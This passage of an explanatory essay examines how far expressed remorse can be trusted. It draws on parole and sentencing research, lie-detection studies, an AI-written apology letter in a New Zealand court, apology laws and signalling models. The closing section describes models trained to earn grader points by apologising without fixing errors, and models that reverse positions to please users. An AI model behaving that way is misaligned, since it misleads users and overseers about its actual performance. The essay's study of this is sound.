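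The evidence for insight is better. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Dynamic Risk* used ratings of sexual offenders on a scale of 16 core changeable features, such as substance abuse and compliance with supervision. It followed 1,289 people for an average of 12.3 years after release, during which 16.9% committed another sexual offence. Insight was one of the few items that consistently helped to predict reoffending once the others were taken into account. Improvement on an item was also associated with less reoffending.

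This result counts against the strongest version of the argument that Shaputis's lawyers made. However, it concerns one kind of offender, and the assessors rated insight on a structured scale, whereas the two commissioners at a parole hearing form an impression. The ratings also don't measure remorse. Together, the studies suggest that whether people understand what led to their offence, and whether they blame others for it, is more informative than whether they admit it or say they are sorry. None of the studies shows that remorse voiced to a parole board predicts later conduct.

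### The innocent prisoner's dilemma

In the invented example, the ten prisoners who didn't voice remorse were the most dangerous group, because all 200 were guilty. Real parole boards also see people who didn't commit the crime, who can either confess falsely or tell the truth and seem remorseless. The legal scholar Daniel Medwed has called this the innocent prisoner's dilemma.

California law forbids the parole board to require an admission of guilt, and state regulations bar it from penalizing a prisoner for refusing to discuss the crime. But most of the commissioners whom Young and Chimowitz interviewed said that such a refusal hurt a prisoner's chances, even though they knew that a prisoner might refuse because he was innocent. One commissioner's main advice to prisoners was to answer every question, including questions about the crime.

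A prisoner who denies the crime takes a different risk. In its 2011 decision, the California Supreme Court said that an implausible denial may support a finding of danger, because the problem is then the prisoner's grasp of the facts, not the failure to confess. The court did not decide whether a board could refuse parole because of a plausible denial alone. Justice Liu described *Palermo*, in which a man said he had shot his former girlfriend by accident, thinking the gun was unloaded. A jury had convicted him of murder, but an appeal court held that his account was plausible enough not to count as evidence of danger.

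Palermo's case was easier than most because he admitted firing the gun and was full of remorse for it. Someone who was across town at the time has nothing to be remorseful about. They can be sorry that the victim died, but a commissioner looking for remorse will notice that they show none. The plausibility test is also hardest on innocent people when the evidence against them is strong but wrong. If a mistaken witness and a faulty forensic test made the case look overwhelming, their truthful denial will look absurd.

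The innocent prisoner's remaining option is to confess. Commissioners distrust vague accounts, so the prisoner would need to learn the details of the crime from the trial record and describe them as memories. This might work, but it could also ruin any later attempt to overturn the conviction. A guilty prisoner can get the same benefit by telling the truth. The system therefore puts the most pressure to lie on innocent prisoners, and the more scrupulous of them will stay in prison longest.

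Something similar can happen to a narrator in an ordinary quarrel. Suppose the car in the hospital story really did break down, the friend is furious, and the narrator writes, "I don't feel guilty, because there was nothing I could do." If the evaluator already agrees with the friend that the narrator is to blame, that sentence will sound callous. The evaluator needs to decide whether the narrator did anything wrong before it treats a lack of remorse as a bad sign.

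### Lower risk does not make the act less wrong

The Lawrence case also shows why a prediction about someone's future conduct shouldn't change the judgment of a past act. The California Supreme Court credited her remorse and insight, and agreed that she was safe to release. In the same opinion, it wrote that there was "no doubt petitioner is culpable" for a premeditated murder. Her remorse helped predict how she would behave at 61, but it had no bearing on how wrong it was to kill Rubye Williams.

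The governor had argued that because the murder was so terrible, Lawrence must still be dangerous. An evaluator that softens its verdict because a narrator seems unlikely to repeat the act makes the opposite mistake by inferring a lesser wrong from low risk. Neither inference is sound, because risk can fall for reasons unrelated to the act. Liu gives the example of a prisoner who is too old and ill to hurt anyone, however little insight he has. His failing health doesn't make his crime less serious.

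If "I feel awful about it" is a sign that the hospital narrator is at all more likely to turn up next time, that helps a friend decide whether to ask for another lift. But it doesn't change how wrong it was to break the first promise.

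## Telling sincere remorse from feigned remorse

A parole board that rewards remorse, or a court that gives credit only for genuine remorse, has to be able to recognise it. The earlier calculations about the hospital story were based on the assumption that every narrator who claims to feel awful really does. Without that assumption, an evaluator needs some way to tell a sincere statement from a false one.

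### Signs in the face, the voice and the words

Feigned remorse seems to look different on video. PsyPost's *Behavioral clues show fabricated versus genuine displays of remorse* (2011) describes a study by the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues, who used video recordings of 31 Canadian undergraduates talking about wrongs they had really committed. The remorse was genuine in some accounts and fabricated in others. The researchers examined nearly 300,000 frames and noted which emotions appeared on each student's face and in what order.

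Students who faked remorse showed a wider range of emotions and hesitated more when they spoke. They more often went straight from a positive expression to a negative one, whereas sincere students tended to pass through a neutral expression first. UBC Okanagan News quotes ten Brinke as saying that students who faked remorse were more likely to show anger and contempt.

A judge can't count expressions frame by frame while a defendant is speaking. The differences are also averages from students who weren't facing prison. A sincere defendant who is terrified of the sentence may stammer and look angry too.

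People do little better than chance when they judge sincerity by watching alone. In van Roeyen, Riem and colleagues (2020), *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image*, 202 participants watched eight silent clips of people crying, each two to seven seconds long. Four of the criers were actors. They classified 57% of the clips correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, and thought 38% of the genuine criers were faking.

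These mistakes affected how participants saw the criers. On a 100-point scale of sincerity, they gave an average of 58 to the criers they believed and 24 to those they didn't, although the average ratings for real criers and actors differed by only five points. They also rated supposed fakers as less reliable and more manipulative, whether or not the tears were real. The clips were very short and had nothing to do with remorse, so people might do better in a courtroom, but sincere people clearly have a lot to lose when others don't believe them.

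Research on lies in general has similar findings. *In their own words* summarises a meta-analysis of 206 studies with 24,483 participants, who correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, for an overall accuracy of 54%. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) still cites that figure. At those rates, an observer who thinks a speaker is 50% likely to be truthful, and then judges them truthful, should raise that probability to only 54%. According to *Accuracy of deception judgments*, people also tend to look deceptive when they badly want to be believed, which could count against a sincere defendant.

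The signs ten Brinke found disappear in writing, where a narrator can delete even a hesitation before sending the message. However, readers may not be much worse than viewers at judging remorse, because viewers make so little use of what they see. Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 people to judge accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented, presented as videos, audio recordings or transcripts. The format made no significant difference to how well participants told truth from lies.

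Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more, and Bogaard and colleagues report that lie-detection methods based on what people say sometimes reach about 70% accuracy. But these clues work best for detecting invented events. A narrator who feigns remorse is usually describing something that really happened, as ten Brinke's students were, so the details come easily and fit together.

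The narrator's statements about feelings are less helpful. Bogaard and colleagues classify mentions of emotion as a clue that doesn't reliably separate liars from truth-tellers. In the hospital story, the narrator's account of the party and the lie about the car could be accurate in every detail even if "I feel awful about it" was false.

### How judges say they recognise remorse

Rossmanith, Tudor and Proeve drew on Kate Rossmanith's interviews with 20 judges and magistrates in New South Wales. Many of them wanted to see remorse in the courtroom, and they were often confident that they could recognize it. Many also wanted evidence of remorse from outside the courtroom, which is probably better evidence because people are bad at reading faces.

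Zhong, Baranoski and colleagues (2014) interviewed 23 criminal judges in Connecticut for *So You're Sorry?*. The judges varied widely in their confidence that they could assess remorse. One said, "I am pretty good at picking out the fakers." Another thought it "the height of arrogance" for judges to believe they could tell from the bench whether someone was remorseful enough.

More of the evidence supports the second judge. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites research showing that people differ very little in how accurately they detect lies. Van Roeyen and colleagues describe another experiment, in which police officers judged videos of people appealing for help to find missing relatives, including some who had murdered the relative. The officers were right 50% of the time, no better than laypeople. Experience as a judge may not help much either, since judges seldom find out whether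 a defendant was really sorry.

The Connecticut judges also interpreted the same behaviour in opposite ways:

| What the defendant does | Favourable or neutral reading | Unfavourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Makes eye contact | Respectful | Disrespectful |
| Hangs their head | Respectful or remorseful | Not remorseful |
| Stays silent | Shy, frightened or mentally ill | Remorseless or not paying attention |
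| Writes to the victim to apologise | May comfort the victim | May intimidate the victim |
| Becomes remorseful late in the case | Treatment or sobriety has changed them | They are acting |
| Enters an *Alford* plea | A tactical decision | "The opposite of remorse" |

In an *Alford* plea, defendants accept a conviction because the prosecution would probably win, but they don't admit committing the crime. Some judges held this against them, even though their lawyers may have advised the plea.

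Zhong and colleagues found that a defendant who hangs their head may look sorry to one judge and sullen to another. Their sample can't show how common each view is, because they recruited judges partly through other judges and began with some who had worked with Yale's psychiatry department.

A few judges paid attention to wording, which an AI evaluator could do too. One considered "I am sorry about what happened" less sincere than "I am sorry for what I did", and another thought that more detailed statements tended to be more sincere. The first phrase is a partial apology and the second is a full one, which shows that the speaker is willing to say they were responsible. But an insincere speaker can learn to use the full apology, and judges already complained that defendants recited "rote remorse" that sounded like their lawyer.

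Greberman and Berryessa (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Remorse and Emotions*, report similar doubts among 61 American state judges. Some worried about "crocodile tears", and many were very sceptical of emotional displays. Several recognised that sincere emotion is hard to express in a courtroom, partly because the judge literally looks down on the defendant. An Oregon judge described a way of expressing remorse that almost everyone can relate to, but worried about missing people who feel remorse and don't know how to show it.

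Mental illness makes it even harder to tell whether remorse is sincere. Most of the Connecticut judges said it changed how they thought about remorse, and a common view was that it "almost neutralizes" remorse, so that neither its presence nor its absence should count for much. One pointed out that medication can leave defendants in "zombie-like states". This caution seems sensible, but the judges tended to treat defendants as either ill or well and paid little attention to the type or severity of the illness. Zhong and colleagues warn that people whose illness is undiagnosed, or who would rather not disclose it, won't benefit from the allowance.

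Other officials are less generous. Berryessa interviewed 151 probation officers, who write reports that help judges decide on a sentence. Some were more suspicious of remorse in people with a psychiatric diagnosis because they thought a diagnosis made someone unpredictable. Officials could therefore make allowances for one defendant's flat voice but hold the same trait against another.

### Whose remorse people discount

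Remorse bias is the tendency to misread or discount remorse in some groups because of stereotypes. Interviews with probation officers suggest how it might work. Officers looked for what Berryessa calls violence "signals", such as gang membership, a long criminal record, a history of drug use, or being male. When they saw these signals, they tended to attribute the crime to the defendant's character and overlook the circumstances. They also found it harder to empathise with the defendant, and so to judge whether the remorse was real. Some female officers, for example, had great difficulty reading male defendants.

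The officers then described these defendants' remorse more negatively in their reports and suggested harsher sentences. Their impressions can influence people who have barely met the defendant. One Connecticut judge quoted in Zhong, *Judging Remorse*, gave "a lot of credence" to what probation officers observed about remorse.

Some of these signals are relevant to sentencing for other reasons. A long criminal record may be a good reason to expect another offence, but it doesn't show that the defendant is feigning remorse for the current one, because a person can be sincerely remorseful after each offence and still reoffend.

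In *Remorse Bias*, Hanan (2018) focuses on Black men in American courts. She argues that an unconscious association between Black people and criminality makes judges less likely to believe a Black defendant's remorse. Because judges also use remorse as a guide to overall character, a judge who expects bad character may disbelieve the remorse, then treat the supposed lack of remorse as proof of bad character.

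Hanan opens with Brock Turner, a white Stanford student who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman. The judge believed Turner's remorse was genuine and sentenced him to six months in prison, which provoked a public outcry. Hanan doesn't claim this case proves racial bias, and nobody can test for it by rerunning the hearing with a Black defendant reading the same statement.

She relies instead on broader patterns. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that between 2012 and 2016, Black men received longer federal sentences than white men in similar situations, and it attributed the difference to decisions in which judges had discretion. Judges with discretion can weigh remorse, but they can also weigh many other factors, so these figures can't show how much of the gap comes from judges disbelieving Black men's remorse.

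The interviews provide more direct evidence about remorse. *New research examines “remorse bias” in legal decision-making* describes two further articles, a review by Berryessa and a study with Greberman based on more than 60 interviews with trial judges. The study proposes a model of how the bias might develop during sentencing and suggests that it may fall most heavily on people who already face criminal stereotypes. Interviews can reveal how judges and officers reason, but to measure the size of the bias, researchers would have to show people identical expressions of remorse from defendants who differ only in race, criminal record or diagnosis.

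Children are also easy to misread. The legal scholar Martha Duncan, whose work Zhong summarises, studied seven children aged 9 to 17 who had committed serious crimes. Adults concluded that a child felt no remorse if the child joked, laughed, looked impassive or even slept peacefully after a killing. Duncan argues that all of these can have other explanations. Joking can be a way of coping, for instance, and some children aren't mature enough to show remorse the way a judge expects.

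An AI evaluator can't see a narrator's skin colour, but dialect, spelling mistakes, or a mention of prison or drugs could trigger the same stereotypes. A narrator who writes "feel proper bad about it tbh" may be as sorry as one who writes "I am filled with the deepest remorse".

The crime can also affect how people judge remorse. In the interviews with South Carolina jurors from death penalty cases, those who thought a killing was planned tended to see the killer as less remorseful. According to Greberman and Berryessa, probation officers took remorse as a sign that defendants had intended less harm and were less responsible for the crime. If people infer a lack of remorse from a deliberate act and then treat that lack of remorse as evidence that the act was deliberate, they count the same evidence twice.

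### The Christchurch apology letters

In February 2026, a judge in Christchurch, New Zealand, had to decide how much weight to give an AI-written apology. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* reports that the defendant, Michae Ngaire Win, had pleaded guilty to arson, burglary, common assault and resisting police.

The Otago Daily Times article *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* reports that in June 2024, Win ran a rope from the fireplace of her rented house to piles of clothing, set fire to the clothes and lay down on her bed. When the heat became unbearable, she broke a window and got out, then went back for a bag of cannabis and a pair of trousers. The fire destroyed the house, and she told police she didn't care about it. In later incidents she spat in a paramedic's face and bit a police officer, who spent two months on light duties. The judge said Win had taken delight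 in telling the officer that she had AIDS.

Win's lawyer, Cindy Lee, told the court that her client had written two letters of apology, one to the judge and one for the victims. After reading them, Judge Tom Gilbert had asked two AI tools to "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending". The results convinced him that AI had also produced Win's letters, "albeit with tweaks around the edges", as ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports. Lee went over to Win in the dock, and Win admitted she had used AI to "help".

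Lee argued that some defendants can't find the right words and have always asked other people for help. Gilbert agreed that AI was a good tool and that not everyone is good with words, and said he didn't think poorly of Win for using it. But he said that using it to draft an apology "undermines the sentiments", and that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" when deciding whether remorse is genuine. The prosecutor, Jade Lancaster, accepted that Win might still be remorseful but criticised the lack of effort.

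Gilbert started from a sentence of 45 months. He took off 15% for the guilty pleas, 20% for Win's background and mental health, and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. Lee had asked for 10% for remorse, which would have shortened the sentence by about ten more weeks. According to Landymore, in *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*, Gilbert said that even 5% "might be viewed as reasonably generous".

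Gilbert was understandably unimpressed, since someone who feels no remorse can get a moving apology from a chatbot in seconds. But so can someone who is desperately sorry, left school at 14 and has never written a formal letter. If remorseful and indifferent defendants are equally likely to submit such a letter, it should not change the judge's opinion, which is very close to what Gilbert said. The letter would be a sign of indifference only if indifferent defendants used AI more often than remorseful ones, and nobody in the reported exchanges offered evidence that they do.

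The letters may not have been the only reason for the small reduction. Win had offered to pay for some of the damage, but a police prosecutor pointed out that she had saved nothing since pleading guilty in March 2025. Lee replied that Win was now off drugs and that having no savings didn't mean she wasn't sorry. Gilbert still allowed 5%, so he evidently didn't conclude that she felt no remorse.

His test of the letters is also limited because most letters of remorse say much the same things, so one that a defendant copied from a friend or wrote with a lawyer's help might resemble a chatbot's too. Win's admission was better evidence of where the words came from. Win at least presented the letters as her own. In an Arizona manslaughter case, by contrast, an AI-generated video presented words of forgiveness imagined by the dead man's sister as his own. An appeal court overturned the killer's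 sentence for that reason in September 2026 (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*).

The content of an apology may be a more useful sign of remorse than who wrote its sentences. A letter that discussed the officer's two months on light duties would suggest that Win had thought about the harm she caused. A chatbot could improve the wording, but somebody would first have to tell it about the officer. This isn't conclusive, since Win could have copied the detail from the case papers.

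An AI evaluator will often be in Gilbert's position, because a narrator can easily have one chatbot polish a story before showing it to another. If the hospital narrator's apology is beautifully written, the evaluator should not treat the style as evidence that the remorse is deep or absent.

### Whether a language model could do better

Research on lies in text gives little reason to expect that a language model can recognise sincere remorse, although it isn't affected by a hanging head and might detect patterns in words that people miss.

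*When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested systems for detecting lies embedded in mostly true accounts, a task close to detecting feigned remorse. The best system, a version of Meta's Llama-3 with extra training for this task, was right 64% of the time. A simpler method based on which words appeared in each statement was right 55% of the time.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports less promising results. Its experiments separated lying from being factually wrong, since people can say something true that they don't believe. Models that had detected deception well in other datasets performed close to chance on these texts. Large language models labelled most of the texts truthful, but tended to label them deceptive when prompted to reason step by step.

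In their explanations, the models also treated factual accuracy and subjective expressions, such as personal opinions, as signs of honesty. A model with this habit might judge the hospital narrator honest because the events sound accurate and "I feel awful about it" sounds personal, but the account would sound the same if the narrator were pretending.

Models have done better in at least one setting. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an earlier study in which accuracy was only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% for statements from real trials. Perhaps trial testimony is easier to judge because it contains factual claims that may conflict or sound implausible. A short statement about feelings contains far fewer such claims.

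Some of the models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may be better at spotting contradictions in a long account. However, the title of *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) suggests that the problem remains. Even a better model could not tell a sincere narrator from an insincere one from the text alone if both typed exactly the same story.

Even measuring how well a model detects remorse would be hard, because researchers can't check whether someone is sorry the way they can check whether someone stayed at a hotel. They can ask volunteers to fake remorse, as in ten Brinke's study, but people following instructions may not write like people trying to win back a friend or avoid blame.

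A detector of feigned remorse could be right more often than not and still do harm. Suppose 80% of narrators who express remorse mean it, and a model correctly classifies 64% of the sincere narrators and 64% of the insincere ones. Out of 1,000 narrators, it would label 416 as insincere, but 288 of those would be sincere. An evaluator that acted on these labels would be wrong about more than two-thirds of the people it accused of faking.

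## Apology law and the incentive to feign remorse

An evaluator that can't tell sincere remorse from feigned remorse by the words alone can still consider what the speaker stood to gain or lose by expressing it. Legislators in dozens of places have passed laws to make apologising safer. Supporters hoped that more people would apologise, while critics feared that the apologies would become meaningless.

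### What the laws protect

An apology law stops a court from treating an apology as proof of liability in a civil case. Without such a law, an American driver who says "I'm sorry, it was my fault" at the roadside gives the injured person evidence to use at trial. As Robbennolt explains in *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), American courts often exclude what people say in mediation or while negotiating a settlement, but a roadside apology comes too early for that protection. Lawyers and insurers have therefore tended to discourage apologies.

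Robbennolt quotes Bruce Neckers, a lawyer whose client had lost her son in an accident. The man responsible eventually tearfully acknowledged his part in it, which greatly affected the settlement. He and his company had wanted to do so soon after the accident, but said their insurer had forbidden it. Neckers thought the mother would never have sued if she had heard the acknowledgment then.

Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986. It keeps expressions of sympathy for an accident victim's pain, suffering or death from counting as an admission of liability, but doesn't clearly address statements of fault. Florida's law requires courts to exclude the sympathetic part of a statement but lets them hear an admission of fault that comes with it. According to the notes to a similar California law, a jury can't hear a driver's "I'm sorry you were hurt", but if the driver adds "I was using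 my cell phone and just didn't see you coming", the jury can hear that part.

These laws protect partial apologies but not full ones. Under Florida's standard, the hospital narrator could safely tell the friend "I'm so sorry you had to wait", but not "I lied about the car". In 2003, Colorado protected admissions of fault too, but only those that health-care providers and their employees make after treatment goes unexpectedly wrong.

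*Why do apology laws fail* (Varela, 2021) reports that the number of American states with an apology law rose from 2 to 38 between 1999 and 2011. Of the 38 laws, 28 were for health-care providers, and only six states protected admissions of fault. Many Australian and Canadian laws protect such admissions and apply to civil liability of any kind.

### Whether a safe apology means anything

The legal writer Lee Taft, whom Robbennolt quotes, argues that people who apologize authentically admit wrongdoing and accept the consequences. If a court can't use the apology against them, they haven't accepted the consequences, and "the moral dimension of apology is entirely eclipsed". The law professor Jonathan Cohen, who has encouraged lawyers to discuss apologies with their clients, concedes that many people will find an apology hollow if the speaker refuses to risk liability.

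Protected apologies might fail because nobody believes them, or they might do harm because people believe them too readily. Cohen, in a passage that Varela quotes, also warns that sophisticated defendants will apologise because they know it is safe, while naive victims will think the apology took courage. A discussion paper from the government of British Columbia raised the related fear that such victims would accept too little money.

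Supporters of the laws reply that without this protection, people usually stay silent. Cohen thinks most people would prefer an apology that carries no financial risk to no apology. For years, both sides argued mainly from principle and anecdote. *Apology Within a Moral Dialectic*, a reply to Robbennolt, calls her experiments a "long-overdue empirical contribution".

### How injured people respond

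In Robbennolt's first experiment, 145 university employees imagined that a neighbour on a bicycle had run into them and broken their arm. The cyclist had been riding fast and reaching for a water bottle, and had almost hit someone else shortly before. Everyone received the same offer to cover their out-of-pocket costs. Some received no apology with it, some received a partial apology, in which the cyclist was sorry they were hurt and hoped they would feel better soon, and some received a full apology, in which the cyclist said the accident was all her fault.

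| Apology | Inclined to accept | Inclined to reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

The partial apology mainly made people unsure. The full apology made them more willing to settle, but the difference between a full apology and none fell just short of statistical significance, with only about 20 people reading each version.

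Participants also rated the cyclist's conduct as less bad after a full apology, at 3.10 on a five-point scale compared with 4.05 after no apology. Yet the speed, the water bottle and the near miss were the same in every version, so the apology told them almost nothing new about the accident. It shouldn't have changed their rating unless they counted the apology itself as part of her conduct, as some may have. They didn't excuse her, since the apology made no difference to how responsible they held her for the accident.

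Robbennolt also varied the law. Some participants learned from another neighbour, a lawyer, that the apology could not be used in court and that the cyclist knew this. Others learned that it could be used. This made no significant difference to how sincere they thought the apology was or whether they would settle. They had still noticed the rule, since they thought an unprotected apology was less likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Within that limit, the result supports Cohen's worry about trusting victims more than it supports the idea that people will dismiss protected apologies.

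According to the Illinois News Bureau, Robbennolt later surveyed more than 550 people about a hypothetical injury and found that apologies generally lowered the amount of money they wanted. Apologies that accepted fault had more effect than those that expressed only sympathy. *Contrition in the Courtroom* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2013) reports that when the evidence of fault was strong, people thought someone who offered only a partial apology, expressing sympathy without accepting fault, would be less careful in future than someone who said nothing. Florida's law therefore protects the kind of apology that was less effective in these studies.

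### How judges respond

Judges mostly observe apologies that defendants make to victims. Rachlinski and colleagues ran six experiments with a total of 996 judges, who each read a case in which the wrongdoer either apologised or did not. In five of the cases, responsibility for the harm or offence was not in dispute. The other was a bankruptcy case, in which judges decided whether to cancel a credit-card debt that a man had run up on a holiday in Cancun.

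| Case | Judges who answered | Average without apology | Average with apology | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement for fingers lost to a faulty saw | 122 | $343,400 | $474,100 | No |
| Settlement for a fall at a barbecue | 85 | $247,700 | $230,900 | No |
| Cancelling the holiday debt (1 = very likely, 6 = very unlikely) | 111 | 4.50 | 4.46 | No |
| Fine for speeding | 102 | $173 | $246 | Yes |
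| Sentence for threatening to kill a judge | 310 | 1.92 years | 1.53 years | Yes |
| Sentence for a street robbery | 241 | 33.4 months | 31.7 months | Yes |

The apology made no clear difference in the first three cases, but in traffic court it increased the fine by about 40%. Rachlinski and colleagues suspect that the judges thought the driver was trying to manipulate them. In both versions, she said that she rarely drove and hadn't seen the roadworks signs, which the police officer admitted were confusing. Another possible explanation is that the judges gave this excuse less weight when she added that she was "entirely to blame".

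The apology did shorten the two criminal defendants' sentences, by about five months for the threat and less than two for the robbery. These results are better evidence about sentencing than the mock-juror studies described earlier, because the groups were larger and consisted of real judges. In those studies, remorse made no significant difference compared with a neutral version. But the comparison here wasn't quite neutral. The defendants who didn't apologise had the chance to speak and said nothing, so some judges may have been punishing silence instead of rewarding an apology.

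Rachlinski and colleagues offer several reasons why apologies might move judges less than victims. Judges weren't injured, so they have less anger for an apology to soothe. They also hear apologies every day from people who want a lighter sentence. Rachlinski and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich, who found that observers are better than recipients at telling sincere apologies from insincere ones. Observers are more likely to remember that the speaker may have been made to apologise. An AI evaluator is also an observer, but it usually cannot determine whether anyone pressured the narrator.

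Lawyers seem to misjudge the effect of an apology. Rachlinski and colleagues showed lawyers the case about the saw and asked them to predict the judges' figures. The lawyers expected the apology to lower the settlement. The judges' average was higher with the apology, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What happened to malpractice claims

The first large study of how apology laws affect real claims, by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu (2011), found fewer of the minor-injury cases that tend to settle quickly. In cases of major injury or death, payments were smaller and settlements came sooner. Rachlinski and colleagues cite this as evidence that the laws work. But as Varela points out, Ho and Liu used public records, which include only claims that ended in a payment.

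McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, used better data from a national insurer that covered 90% of American doctors in one specialty from 2004 to 2014. The data included claims that never became lawsuits. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, apology laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment. For other doctors, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

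*The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2017) examined hospital stays for heart attacks and found no evidence that apology laws reduced defensive medicine, which is treatment that doctors give partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If anything, patients received more treatment. Varela also describes a 2021 study by McMichael in which malpractice insurance premiums rose after the laws were introduced in all three specialties he examined.

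The increase in lawsuits has two competing explanations. McMichael and colleagues suggest that an apology can tell patients about a mistake they hadn't known about. Surgical patients often know that something went wrong, but someone whose doctor missed a diagnosis may learn of it only from the apology. On this explanation, patients believe the apology and sue because it works as an admission, much as "I feel awful about it" can reveal that a vague narrator did something wrong.

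Varela argues instead that the laws encourage insincere apologies, which patients then reject. He uses a mathematical model in which some defendants want to restore the relationship and others only want to avoid a trial. When an apology can be used in court, only defendants who care enough about the relationship risk making one, so the patient has reason to believe them. Once the law removes that risk, the other defendants apologise too. Patients can no longer tell the two groups apart, and some who would have settled go to court.

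Varela's model predicts that the laws do most harm to long relationships, where sincere doctors had been willing to risk apologising. This fits the difference between surgeons, who may see a patient for one operation, and doctors who see the same patient for years. But Varela built his model to explain existing findings, so the fit is weak support for it. His explanation also requires people to distrust protected apologies, and Robbennolt's participants didn't. Insurance records don't show whether a doctor apologised, let alone meant it, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

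### When an apology works as a signal

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A signal is more informative when some kinds of people find it worth sending and others don't. Ho has applied this idea to apologies, and Rachlinski and colleagues cite his 2012 paper for describing an effective apology as a costly signal.

In a hypothetical case, two cyclists have each injured a neighbour, and apologising would save each of them $1,000 in the settlement. The first cyclist also wants to stay friends with her neighbour, which is worth another $3,000 to her. The second doesn't care about the friendship. If the neighbour could use the apology in court, it would cost each cyclist $2,000 on average. The first cyclist would still apologise because she would gain $4,000, but the second would gain only $1,000, so he would keep quiet. A neighbour who receives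 an apology can therefore infer that the cyclist values the friendship.

If an apology law removes the $2,000 cost, both cyclists apologise and the neighbours can't tell them apart. If the cost had been $5,000, neither would have apologised without the law, so the law wouldn't have destroyed any useful signal. An apology separates the two cyclists only if it costs more than $1,000 and less than $4,000. The cost has to be more than an apology is worth to the insincere cyclist, but it can be the same for both.

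Murat Mungan's *Don't Say You're Sorry Unless You Mean It* (2012) proposes setting a price on apologies that would make them credible. But whether someone pays depends on what they can afford as well as how sorry they are. A rich cyclist who doesn't care about the neighbour might pay $2,000 to avoid an argument, while a poor one who cares a great deal might not have the money.

People seem to judge an apology as more sincere when the person apologizing gives up more to make it. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ohtsubo and Watanabe that found this. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho, List and Muir, 2019) reports a similar result from a field experiment with about 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies were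 worse than sending nothing, particularly when a customer had received several. The researchers measured what customers did next, so the experiment shows which apologies win back business, not whether anyone at Uber felt remorse.

In the hospital story, the narrator risks nothing by telling an evaluator "I feel awful about it," because the friend will never hear it. Telling the friend about the party could end the friendship, so a narrator who has already done that has taken a risk that someone who felt no remorse would probably have avoided. The evaluator would still have only the narrator's word that the conversation took place.

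### How feigning weakens the evidence

The earlier calculation, in which 70% of careless narrators and 35% of deliberate ones voiced sincere remorse, left out feigning. Now suppose that a share *f* of everyone else feigns remorse. Among careless people, 30% would not have voiced sincere remorse, so feigning adds 0.3*f* to the 0.7 who voice it. Among deliberate wrongdoers, it adds 0.65*f* to the 0.35. The likelihood ratio becomes:

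(0.7 + 0.3*f*) / (0.35 + 0.65*f*)

The table shows the results for an evaluator that starts with even odds.

| Share of the others who feign | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a careless lapse if the narrator voices remorse | Chance of a careless lapse if the narrator is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 67% | 32% |
| 10% | 1.76 | 64% | 32% |
| 25% | 1.51 | 60% | 32% |
| 50% | 1.26 | 56% | 32% |
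| 75% | 1.10 | 52% | 32% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 50% | Nobody is silent |

Feigning makes stated remorse weaker evidence of lesser wrongdoing, but silence still counts against a narrator as much as before. Feigning removes the same proportion of careless and deliberate narrators from the silent group, so that group still has 30 careless narrators for every 65 deliberate ones. A narrator who is deeply sorry but finds it hard to say so is therefore no better off when the evaluator becomes more sceptical of stated remorse.

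This also means the incentive to feign remorse never disappears. Even when half of the others are feigning, a narrator can raise the evaluator's estimate from 32% to 56% by adding one sentence of remorse. If feigning has no downside and people understand how the evaluator works, more of them will do it, until almost everyone voices remorse and the evaluator can learn nothing from it. A user can even submit the same story with and without the sentence and keep the more lenient verdict.

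The result for silence depends on the assumption that careless and deliberate people feign at the same rate, but deliberate wrongdoers may have more to hide. Suppose 80% of the deliberate people who would otherwise have kept quiet feign remorse, but only 20% of the careless ones do. Then 76% of careless people and 87% of deliberate people voice remorse, so stated remorse makes a careless lapse slightly less likely, while silence raises the chance of one to 65%. An evaluator without information about who is feigning therefore can't determine whether stated remorse makes a careless lapse more or less likely.

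As at a parole hearing, people are probably more likely to feign remorse when more is at stake. Someone who privately asks a chatbot how to make things up to a friend has little reason to pretend, although they may enjoy a sympathetic answer. Someone who knows that a company will use the model's verdict to decide a complaint has much more reason to pretend. The same statement of remorse could therefore be reasonable evidence in the first case and almost worthless in the second.

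### Training models to sound sorry

AI models can learn to feign remorse without planning to deceive anyone. When one model grades another's answers during training, the kinds of answers that score well become more common. Suppose a customer-service model keeps sending people the wrong refund. Some of its replies briefly correct the amount, while others apologise at length without fixing the mistake. If the grader gives extra points for contrition, the long apologies will become more common, whether or not the model gets better at refunds.

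Eventually the model will apologise after every mistake, as in the bottom row of the table. The grader will then learn nothing from its apologies about which mistakes the model will repeat, but will still award points for them. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite research in which language models often apologised superficially, or reversed their stated positions, to satisfy a user's immediate feedback.

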